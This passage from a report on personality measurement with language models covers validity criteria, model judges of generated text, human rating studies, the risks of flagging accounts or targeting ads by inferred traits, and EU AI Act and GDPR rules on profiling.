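| Content validity | Whether the model recognises the full range of ways people express the trait |
| Face validity | Whether the people being scored find the task and the explanation relevant |
| Ecological validity | How closely the test texts resemble everyday writing |
| Reliability | Agreement across prompt wordings, dates, questionnaire items and models |
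| Unidimensionality | Whether the score reflects one trait or a mixture |
| Fairness | Errors for each gender, age group and other relevant group |
| Uncertainty | A range for each person's score as well as an average error |
| Standardisation | The comparison group that gives a score its meaning |
| Usefulness | Whether decisions improve once the harm from wrong scores is counted |

One group of researchers does not expect every study to test every kind of validity, and would start with agreement with an outside standard. Content validity is easy to overlook. To test it, they took phrases that clinicians had judged to be plain expressions of a problem and counted how many a model detected. One system, built on LIWC's word counts and trained on 300 crisis-line conversations, detected 74% of the phrases on average but only 21% for the type of problem it detected worst. A similar test for personality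 could use sentences such as "I dread parties". A scorer could miss these and still correlate respectably with a questionnaire.

### When a model wrote the text

Developers often use one model to judge whether another model's text shows a given personality or sounds like a given person. If a chatbot wrote the text, the judgment can't be checked against a human writer's questionnaire answers. Researchers have tried three substitutes: the chatbot's own questionnaire answers, the personality described in its prompt, and ratings by human readers.

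A chatbot's own answers about itself are a poor standard for checking the scores. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models answer 300 questions about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the answers were very consistent. But across the 25 models, the answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with how human readers rated the models' replies to ordinary requests.

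In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use the prompt as the standard. They rewrote the 44 statements of a Big Five questionnaire as open questions about how a model writes, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5. On 44 answers, its scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three human experts. The test was easy because every answer had to include a word such as "always" or "rarely". GPT-4 Turbo had also written the answers it scored.

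Zheng and colleagues told three models to show a trait at levels from very low to very high, and treated the instructed level as the correct score. Scores generally rose with the instructed level. But models instructed to be extremely disagreeable mostly scored 2 or 3, and Llama 3's neuroticism score fell to about 2 when its prompt called for the maximum. Zheng and colleagues suspect that safety training stopped the models from playing the extremes. If so, the judge correctly scored answers that didn't follow the instructions. The judge could equally have misread the answers, and we can't tell which from the prompt alone.

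### The round trip from profile to story and back

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, started from the scores of real people. Their 290 participants had filled in the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire with six traits, including honesty-humility, which the Big Five lacks, and emotionality, a relative of neuroticism. The study had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers, together with some facts about their life and appearance, into a description of about 1,000 words.
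2. GPT-4.1 played the person described and answered a 24-part life-story interview, at a length of about 8,000 words.
3. Another model, which saw only the story, filled in the 60 statements as that person would.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated with the real people's scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Wigler and colleagues compare this with 0.89, the typical correlation when people answered a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. They repeated the test with ten models writing the stories and three scoring them, and the average correlations for the ten writing models ranged from 0.64 to 0.74.

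They also checked for shortcuts and found that no sentence in the stories came close to copying a questionnaire statement. After they removed the biographical facts from the descriptions, two models still picked the right description for a story out of five in 79% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing.

The result is far above anything in this report from zero-shot scoring of human writing because of the test's design. Claude had each person's answers to all 60 statements, and GPT-4.1 had instructions to act them out. Scoring Claude's description directly, without a story, gave a correlation of 0.88. The test therefore starts with a nearly complete profile and measures how much of it is lost in the story. Ruth, by contrast, writes to arrange a lift or dispute a bill, and her personality comes through only incidentally.

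The models may also share stereotypes. Suppose they all associate tidy desks with conscientiousness. GPT-4.1 would give its conscientious characters tidy desks, and Sonnet would rate those characters as conscientious because of the desks. The correlation would be high even if conscientious people's desks were no tidier than anyone else's.

Results from real people's words are much lower. Wigler and colleagues cite a model trained on life-story interviews with 1,409 people, which reached about 0.40. For three-minute conversations by 248 of their own participants, the figures ranged from 0.05 to 0.42 depending on the trait. They say the 0.75 is not directly comparable with results from human text.

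They also compared ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the invented stories and the same people's real conversations. The correlations averaged 0.18. They report nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five of the printed p-values meet their own threshold of 0.005.

A round trip, which tests whether a scorer can recover a trait from text written to display it, is still a useful check. A scorer that fails is unlikely to do better on a real person's emails, but passing is not evidence that it judges real writers accurately.

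The study also measured a bias that the 0.75 does not reflect. Without any profile, three models rated themselves at or near 5 out of 5 for honesty-humility and conscientiousness and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality, while people average 3.4, 3.7 and 3.3 respectively. This default raised the story scores for honesty-humility by 1.78 points, and the profiles lowered them by only 1.41. Two scoring models from different companies had almost the same pattern of bias across traits, with a correlation of 0.994, so averaging their scores would not remove the bias.

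### Circular judging

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) tests whether a model can imitate a particular person's writing. It measures style rather than personality, but judges of personality can fail in the same way as judges of style. For each of 50 bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004, Qwen 3 32B wrote five posts using each of four methods, 1,000 posts in total, and GLM-4 32B judged them. Both are fairly small open models, and Sawant ran compressed versions on a single Apple computer.

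The judge read ten of a blogger's real posts, wrote five yes-or-no questions about distinctive traits of their style, and used them to check the new posts. Separately, it compared each new post with a real one and decided whether the same person could have written both. Sawant also used LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognise when two texts have the same author.

| Text being judged | Style traits present | Judged to be by the same author | LUAR similarity |
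|---|---|---|---|
| The blogger's own posts | 43% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Other bloggers' posts | 39% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Model, told nothing about the blogger | 38% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Model, given five sample posts | 43% | 31% | 0.51 |
| Model, given a written style profile | 54% | 29% | 0.50 |
| Model, given samples, other authors' posts to avoid and style statistics | 45% | 36% | 0.49 |

By the judge's trait lists, posts written from a style profile were more like the blogger than the blogger's own posts were. Qwen made the profile by reading some of the blogger's posts and listing salient features of the style, much as the judge did to make its questions, so the trait lists were not an independent test of the profile. By LUAR's measure, the profile gave no such advantage, and all four methods produced text that was less like the blogger than a random other blogger's posts were. Some of that gap may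 come from format, since the model was writing to a summary and the bloggers were not.

Sawant sensibly chose a judge from a different model family so that it would not favour its own text. This did not prevent the circularity, because both models had done the same task on the same author's posts.

The lists were also unstable. Sawant had the judge extract traits three times for each of ten bloggers and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of traits two lists share divided by the number of different traits across both. Two lists of five that share two traits contain eight different traits, so their index is 0.25. The average was 0.22, so two lists of five would typically share fewer than two traits. If differently worded versions of one trait counted as different, the true overlap was higher. Even so, the lists barely separated the real author from strangers, at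 43% and 39%.

The judge also attributed 22% of the model's generic posts to the blogger, compared with 7% of posts by other real people. This is probably partly because the model wrote about the same subject as the blogger's post. When the prompts quoted the blogger's first sentence instead of giving a neutral summary, the model's figure rose to 50%.

### Telling one trait from another

A judge that can tell warm from cold may still confuse warm with outgoing. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models score from 1 to 5 how well a reply fitted a described personality. When the wrong description was the exact opposite of the right one, GPT-5.4 scored the right one higher in 97% of cases. When there were two closer alternatives, such as a reply written for a different trait in the same situation, it scored the right match above both in only 45% of cases.

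Part of that drop comes from ties, which are likely on a five-point scale and which this measure counts as failures. When pairs were compared one at a time, with half credit for a tie, GPT-5.4 scored 79%. Li and colleagues propose having the judge choose among three options for each of three aspects of a reply, then calculating the score from the probabilities it gives the options. With Qwen2.5, an older open model, this method scored 68% on the strict measure and 81% on pairs. Its score on pairs was only two points above GPT-5.4's, so much of its advantage on the strict measure seems to come from breaking ties. The method requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

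### What human readers add

Human readers are the best available standard for whether a text comes across as warm or anxious, but a few readers are not enough. Contreras collected 906 ratings from 151 people. Single ratings agreed poorly, with ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43, and even averages of about 37 ratings per model had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62. Scores from three model judges, none of which rated its own company's models, correlated with the human averages at 0.51. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the correlation to about 0.77, but this is a rough estimate because the study covered only 25 models.

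Human ratings can also reveal a bias that the judges share. The judges' ratings of how long-winded a model was correlated with its word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 and with the human ratings at 0.18, a difference that only just reached significance. A developer who compared the self-descriptions only with the judges' ratings would have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate, and agreement between judges cannot reveal this kind of error. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, which compared two judges in 2026 on averages of 20 dialogues each, treats their agreement only as evidence of consistency.

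Higher figures for agreement between model judges and people often come from easier tests. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people agreed with a model judge 91% of the time, but the test used only pairs where the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. *PERSONA* (2026) reports correlations above 0.87 between model judges and experts who could not see how strongly the researchers had steered each text towards a trait. Steered texts probably differ more than the replies of two ordinary chatbots do, so model judges may agree less with people on ordinary replies.

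### A procedure for judging generated text

1. Write the trait definitions before generating anything, with examples of low, middling and high text, and use the same definitions throughout. If the target is a particular person, extract their traits once, from texts that the writing model never sees.
2. Give the writing model neutral summaries of topics, so that it can't copy the person's phrasing from the prompt.
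3. Use a judge from another model family, and don't show the writing model the judge's questions.
4. Score some baselines in the same way: real texts by the target person, texts by other people on the same topics, model text with no personality instruction, and text written for a different trait. If the imitation beats the real author, or strangers score about as well as the author does, the measure is at fault.
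5. Report repeat-run stability and cross-model agreement for each trait, using the repeat test on 50 texts described earlier. Include a change of scale, since Li and colleagues found that moving from five points to seven could noticeably change a judge's results.
6. Have people rate a random sample without knowing which text came from which version. Include middling texts as well as extremes.
7. Compare group averages before relying on any single score.

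Suppose a developer tests an instruction to be more agreeable by having a judge score 100 replies written with it and 100 without. The average scores are 3.9 and 3.4, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the scores are normally distributed, a random reply with the instruction outscores a random reply without it only about 64% of the time, so the judge can't reliably pick out the more agreeable of two replies.

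The gap could still come from a shared bias. If the instruction also made the replies longer, and the judge rates longer replies as kinder, a sample of 10,000 replies would show the same 0.5 gap. Comparing replies of similar length would test that explanation, and the human ratings would show whether readers notice any difference in agreeableness.

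## Using the scores in moderation and user modelling

Averages are little help to a moderator, who judges one account at a time, or to an assistant that stores a guess about a user and may reuse it whenever they return.

### Judging a message and judging its writer

Suppose a user sends an apparent stranger the message "I know which school your kids go to". A moderator can treat it as a threat without knowing anything about the sender's personality. If the two are neighbours who share the school run, the sender can explain this and get the decision reversed, because the dispute is about a message that both sides can read.

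Models that judge messages also make mistakes, such as treating a quoted insult as the writer's own or missing hostility in a message that a chatbot has made more polite. But a second reader can catch many of these mistakes by comparing the message with the rule. A second reader can't check a judgment that someone has a hostile personality this way, because every post it is based on may be within the rules.

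Moderators can still consider what someone has done on the platform without judging their character. Three confirmed threats in a month justify a stronger response than one, and a hundred messages to the same person in a day can be harassment even if each is polite.

### Ten posts and 100,000 accounts

Suppose a model rates the agreeableness of a platform's 100,000 users from each user's latest ten posts, and the platform flags the lowest-scoring tenth as "hostile personalities". To check the flags, we can define hostile users as the tenth who would score lowest on an agreeableness questionnaire. The base rate, meaning the share of users who are hostile in this sense, is then one in ten.

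With a correlation of 0.30 between the model's scores and the questionnaire, the earlier screening figures apply directly, and 22% of the flags are correct. The platform flags 10,000 people, about 7,800 of whom are not in the hostile group, and misses about 7,800 people who are in it.

One in ten is a very broad definition of hostile. Narrower ones make the flags fewer but a larger share of them wrong.

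| Share of users who are hostile | Accounts flagged | Wrong flags, r = 0.30 | Wrong flags, r = 0.16 | Wrong flags if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 7,800 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,300 | 4,500 | 4,750 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 940 | 970 | 990 |

The column for 0.16 is probably closer to the truth, because the 0.30 comes from 200 Facebook updates per person. If 20 updates have a reliability of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.16 for ten updates.

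Even a correct flag shows only that someone would call themselves disagreeable on a questionnaire. Such a person may argue for years without breaking a rule. To justify acting on the flags, the platform would need to show that they predict later rule-breaking better than the account's record does.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The wrong flags would fall more heavily on some groups of people than others. Suppose 10,000 of the users spend a week arguing about the closure of their local hospital, and the topic lowers their agreeableness scores by one standard deviation. That figure is invented, and Harry and colleagues found mild evidence against such shifts on Reddit. If the platform set its cut-off to flag one user in ten based on ordinary posts, it would flag 39% of the people in the hospital argument, or 3,900 people. If they are no more hostile than anyone else, only 1,000 of them belong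 in the hostile group, so at least 2,900 of the flags are wrong.

Repeated checks cause a similar problem with bad weeks. Suppose a platform rescores everyone weekly and a typical user's posts fall below the cut-off in one week out of 50. About 65% of such users would be flagged at least once a year (1 − 0.98^52). This calculation treats the weeks as independent, but bad weeks tend to come together, so in practice more of the flags would go to people who are ill, bereaved or out of work. The date-split test would show how large the problem is.

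Men would also get more than their share, because the models exaggerate the gender gap in agreeableness. On the same assumptions as before, men would make up about 43% of the least agreeable tenth of Peters and Matz's sample based on the participants' own answers, but about 74% based on the models' scores.

### What EU law allows in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban rests on the principle, stated in Recital 42 of the Act's preamble, that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour".

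The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers only predictions of criminal offences, and only those based solely on profiling or personality. It therefore doesn't apply to a platform that predicts rude comments. It may apply to a company that scores its users' personalities for the police, because the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to private actors asked to work on behalf of law enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

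Another part of Article 5 may matter more to platforms. It bans systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or that happens in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. Suspending someone who has broken no rule because a model rated their posts as disagreeable looks like the first kind of treatment, and refusing them a flat for the same reason looks like the second. It is harder to predict how regulators would treat a flag based on ten posts, since lawyers could argue over whether ten posts amount to evaluation over a period of time.

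Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 added bans on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse images, but left these two unchanged.

The same regulation did change the timetable for hiring. *Annex III* of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or allocate tasks according to personal traits. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores applicants' written answers partly on linguistic criteria and ranks the applicants for interview. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines include systems that produce suitability scores even when a person makes the final decision. A system in a listed area that profiles people can't use the Act's exemption for systems with little influence on decisions.

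The AI Act's high-risk rules include duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026. A hiring tool already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. In December 2026, an employer in the EU can therefore score cover letters for conscientiousness without meeting these rules.

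Data protection law already applies, however. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, interests, health or behaviour. Scoring Ruth's personality from her messages fits that definition. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

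An automatic rejection for a job would normally count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, while a slightly warmer greeting from a chatbot would not. Having a person sign off on the score may not avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient relies heavily on it.

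The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped those changes. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that their position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that it would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", with a right to object. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February. The current GDPR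 applies until the institutions agree.

### What an assistant stores about its user

Most stored personality guesses change how an assistant talks to someone and what it suggests, but never lead to a legally significant decision.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, divide the process into two steps. In their example, a woman asks ChatGPT to edit a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client's files tonight. The first step extracts what she said, and products usually call the results memories. The second step draws conclusions she didn't state, such as that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and assigns a confidence level, here 78%. One design for such systems, called a general user model, also looks up earlier records about the person and revises its conclusions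 as new messages arrive.

Ruth could leave several kinds of record in one afternoon:

| What Ruth writes | What the assistant could store | Kind of record | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep your answers under 100 words" | Wants short answers | Stated preference | Ruth asking for longer ones |
| "I talked to so many parents I lost my voice" | Talked to many parents at an open day | Reported fact | Rereading the message |
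| The same sentence | Outgoing | Inferred trait | Evidence from other weeks and settings |

The first record doesn't need to be validated against a questionnaire, because Ruth knows how long she wants answers to be and will notice at once if the assistant gets it wrong. The third record is a guess about how she has behaved over years, based on what she wrote on one Thursday, and she may never see it.

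A system can also become more confident in a wrong guess without new evidence, because the guess affects how it interprets later chats. Suppose Ruth first asks for help turning down an invitation. The system starts with even odds that she is shy and treats the request as three times as likely to come from a shy person, so its confidence rises to 75%. Her next ten chats are about invoices and recipes, which are not evidence either way. But the model's prompt now includes "probably shy", and the model treats each chat as 1.2 times as likely to come from a shy person. The odds rise to 3 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 18.6 to 1, which is 95% confidence. If she then asks for help hosting 40 people from her choir, and the system counts that as three to one against shyness, its confidence falls only to 86%. It would have fallen to 50% if the system had treated the ten chats as neutral.

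Adapting to the guess makes this worse. If the assistant offers Ruth only quiet evenings because of a guess that she is shy, and she accepts one, her choice will seem to confirm the guess. A system can avoid much of the problem by keeping the date and original message with every guess, rescoring from the messages without showing the model its old conclusion, and deleting guesses after a few months unless new evidence supports them.

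Whether storing traits helps the user is a separate question. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which records of a user's history improved a model's personalised answers. That is a reason to remember what Ruth has asked for and chosen, but adding a trait label might not improve the answers further. A fair test would randomly give people one of four assistants: one that doesn't adapt, one that follows their stated preferences, one that adapts to their inferred traits, and one that adapts to another user's inferred traits. If people like the last two equally, any benefit does not come from matching the user's own traits.

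Adapting answers to a user's inferred personality probably has a small effect. In ordinary assistant chats, GPT-4's personality scores correlated with self-report at about 0.12. Suppose extraversion has a fairly strong correlation of 0.30 with wanting chatty answers. If the chats reveal that preference only through extraversion, the score correlates with it at 0.12 × 0.30, or about 0.04. Asking the user would settle whether they want chatty answers.

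### How people react to the guesses

Monteiro and colleagues also built a tool that showed people what a model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences, about twelve each. Each user picked half of theirs, and the tool picked the other half as the most sensitive.

On average, the 18 participants were curious rather than upset. Their mean comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, for which mean comfort was 1.7. One woman was startled that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated.

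Some of the discomfort came from errors. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. Another had made a single request, which the tool treated as a habit. In other cases, people rated the inference as accurate but saw no reason for an assistant to know it, which was true of 23 of the 166 inferences rated as accurate.

The 77% covers six categories of inference, only one of which was psychological traits, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of personality scores. The other categories included interests and goals, which people often mention outright. The Barnum effect may also have raised the ratings. The participants were familiar with AI and willing to upload their chat histories, so they may be more relaxed about inferences than most people.

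The clearest result was that people's comfort depended on who used the inferences. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services acting on the user's behalf. People wanted to correct wrong inferences, and to keep some correct ones while limiting who could see them, so a system that offers only a delete button meets neither wish well.

### Weak guesses about millions of people

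Removing names from chat logs does not stop this kind of inference. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, guess each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

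The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how common each is.

| | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model correctly inferred someone's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their history, compared with 70% for age. The result for country may be somewhat too high because some place names may have stayed in the text. The paper's introduction describes software that removed named people and places, but the methods section describes using it only to audit what people disclosed.

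Even with everything a person had written, the model still identified only half of the women as women, and it recognized none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Its written reasons showed that it took technical questions as a sign of a man, and fluent English or technical skill as a sign of an American or a European. It assigned about half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country. More text gave the model more chances to apply the same stereotypes, and wrong guesses about personality could persist in the same way.

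Zaman and Garimella did not test personality, which is much harder to infer than country. But weak scores can still do harm when someone uses them on enough people. Suppose an advertiser of high-interest loans wants to reach anxious people, and a platform with 10 million users offers neuroticism scores that correlate with self-report at only 0.12. If the ads go to the million highest scorers, about 140,000 of them will belong to the most anxious tenth of users, compared with 100,000 if the advertiser had picked a million users at random. The ads would therefore reach about 40,000 more of the most anxious users, even though about 86% of the people selected would not belong to that group.

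Advertisers lose very little on each wrong guess, so low accuracy doesn't deter them from using the scores. When moderators or employers use them, a wrong guess can deprive someone of an account or a job. Saying that the scores are too inaccurate to matter is therefore a poor defence of a profiling system. People the system misjudges may also suffer because they will have trouble disproving a label they don't know about.

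Zaman and Garimella argue that laws like the GDPR protect the data people hand over but offer almost no protection against what companies infer from it. That is too strong where the GDPR's Article 22 applies, because it restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But a single ad's effect may be too minor to qualify, even when the campaign reaches a million people.

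### When a guess is worth using

Inferred traits are best used where little is at stake, the user can see the guess, and one click changes it. If an assistant tells a user "you seem to like detailed plans, so I've added a checklist", she can keep the checklist or switch it off. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds of her time, and a right one may give her something she wouldn't have thought to request. Guesses can also help with new users, who have no recorded preferences. Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues valued the inferences for their own sake, and one compared them to a journal.

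The case against using the trait holds even if the checklist is harmless. A guess that Ruth can see and reject is useful mainly because she corrects it, and once she has, the assistant can use her stated preference instead of the trait. A stored "anxious" label that softens an assistant's tone could also be used later to select ads, and Ruth's consent to the first use doesn't imply consent to the second.

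A personality score can contribute less to a decision when a mistake would do more harm. A good rule is to let an assistant use a guess about a user's personality within the conversation that prompted it, and to store only what the user confirms.

| Use | What a wrong score costs | Evidence to demand first | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an assistant's tone or format | An annoying answer | A randomised test against stated preferences and against another user's traits | Ask, or offer a setting |
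| Keeping traits in a long-term profile | Repeated misreadings, and exposure if others get the profile | Stable scores in the date-split test, and a measured benefit to users | Dated facts and preferences that the user can edit |
| Showing people their own personality | A false belief about themselves | People can pick their own profile over a stranger's | A standard questionnaire with published averages |
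| Choosing ads | Pressure on people when they are vulnerable | An outside audit of who sees which ads; accuracy alone is no safeguard | Ads that match the current request, with no stored trait |
| Flagging accounts for moderation | Lost access or reach for someone who broke no rule | Flags predict later violations better than the account's record does, with errors counted by topic and gender | Judge each message, and count confirmed violations |
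| Hiring or promotion | A lost job | Scores predict performance in that job, with errors reported for each group | A work sample or a structured interview |
| Predicting crime | Suspicion, surveillance or arrest | None would be enough in the EU if the prediction rests solely on personality | Investigate verifiable facts |
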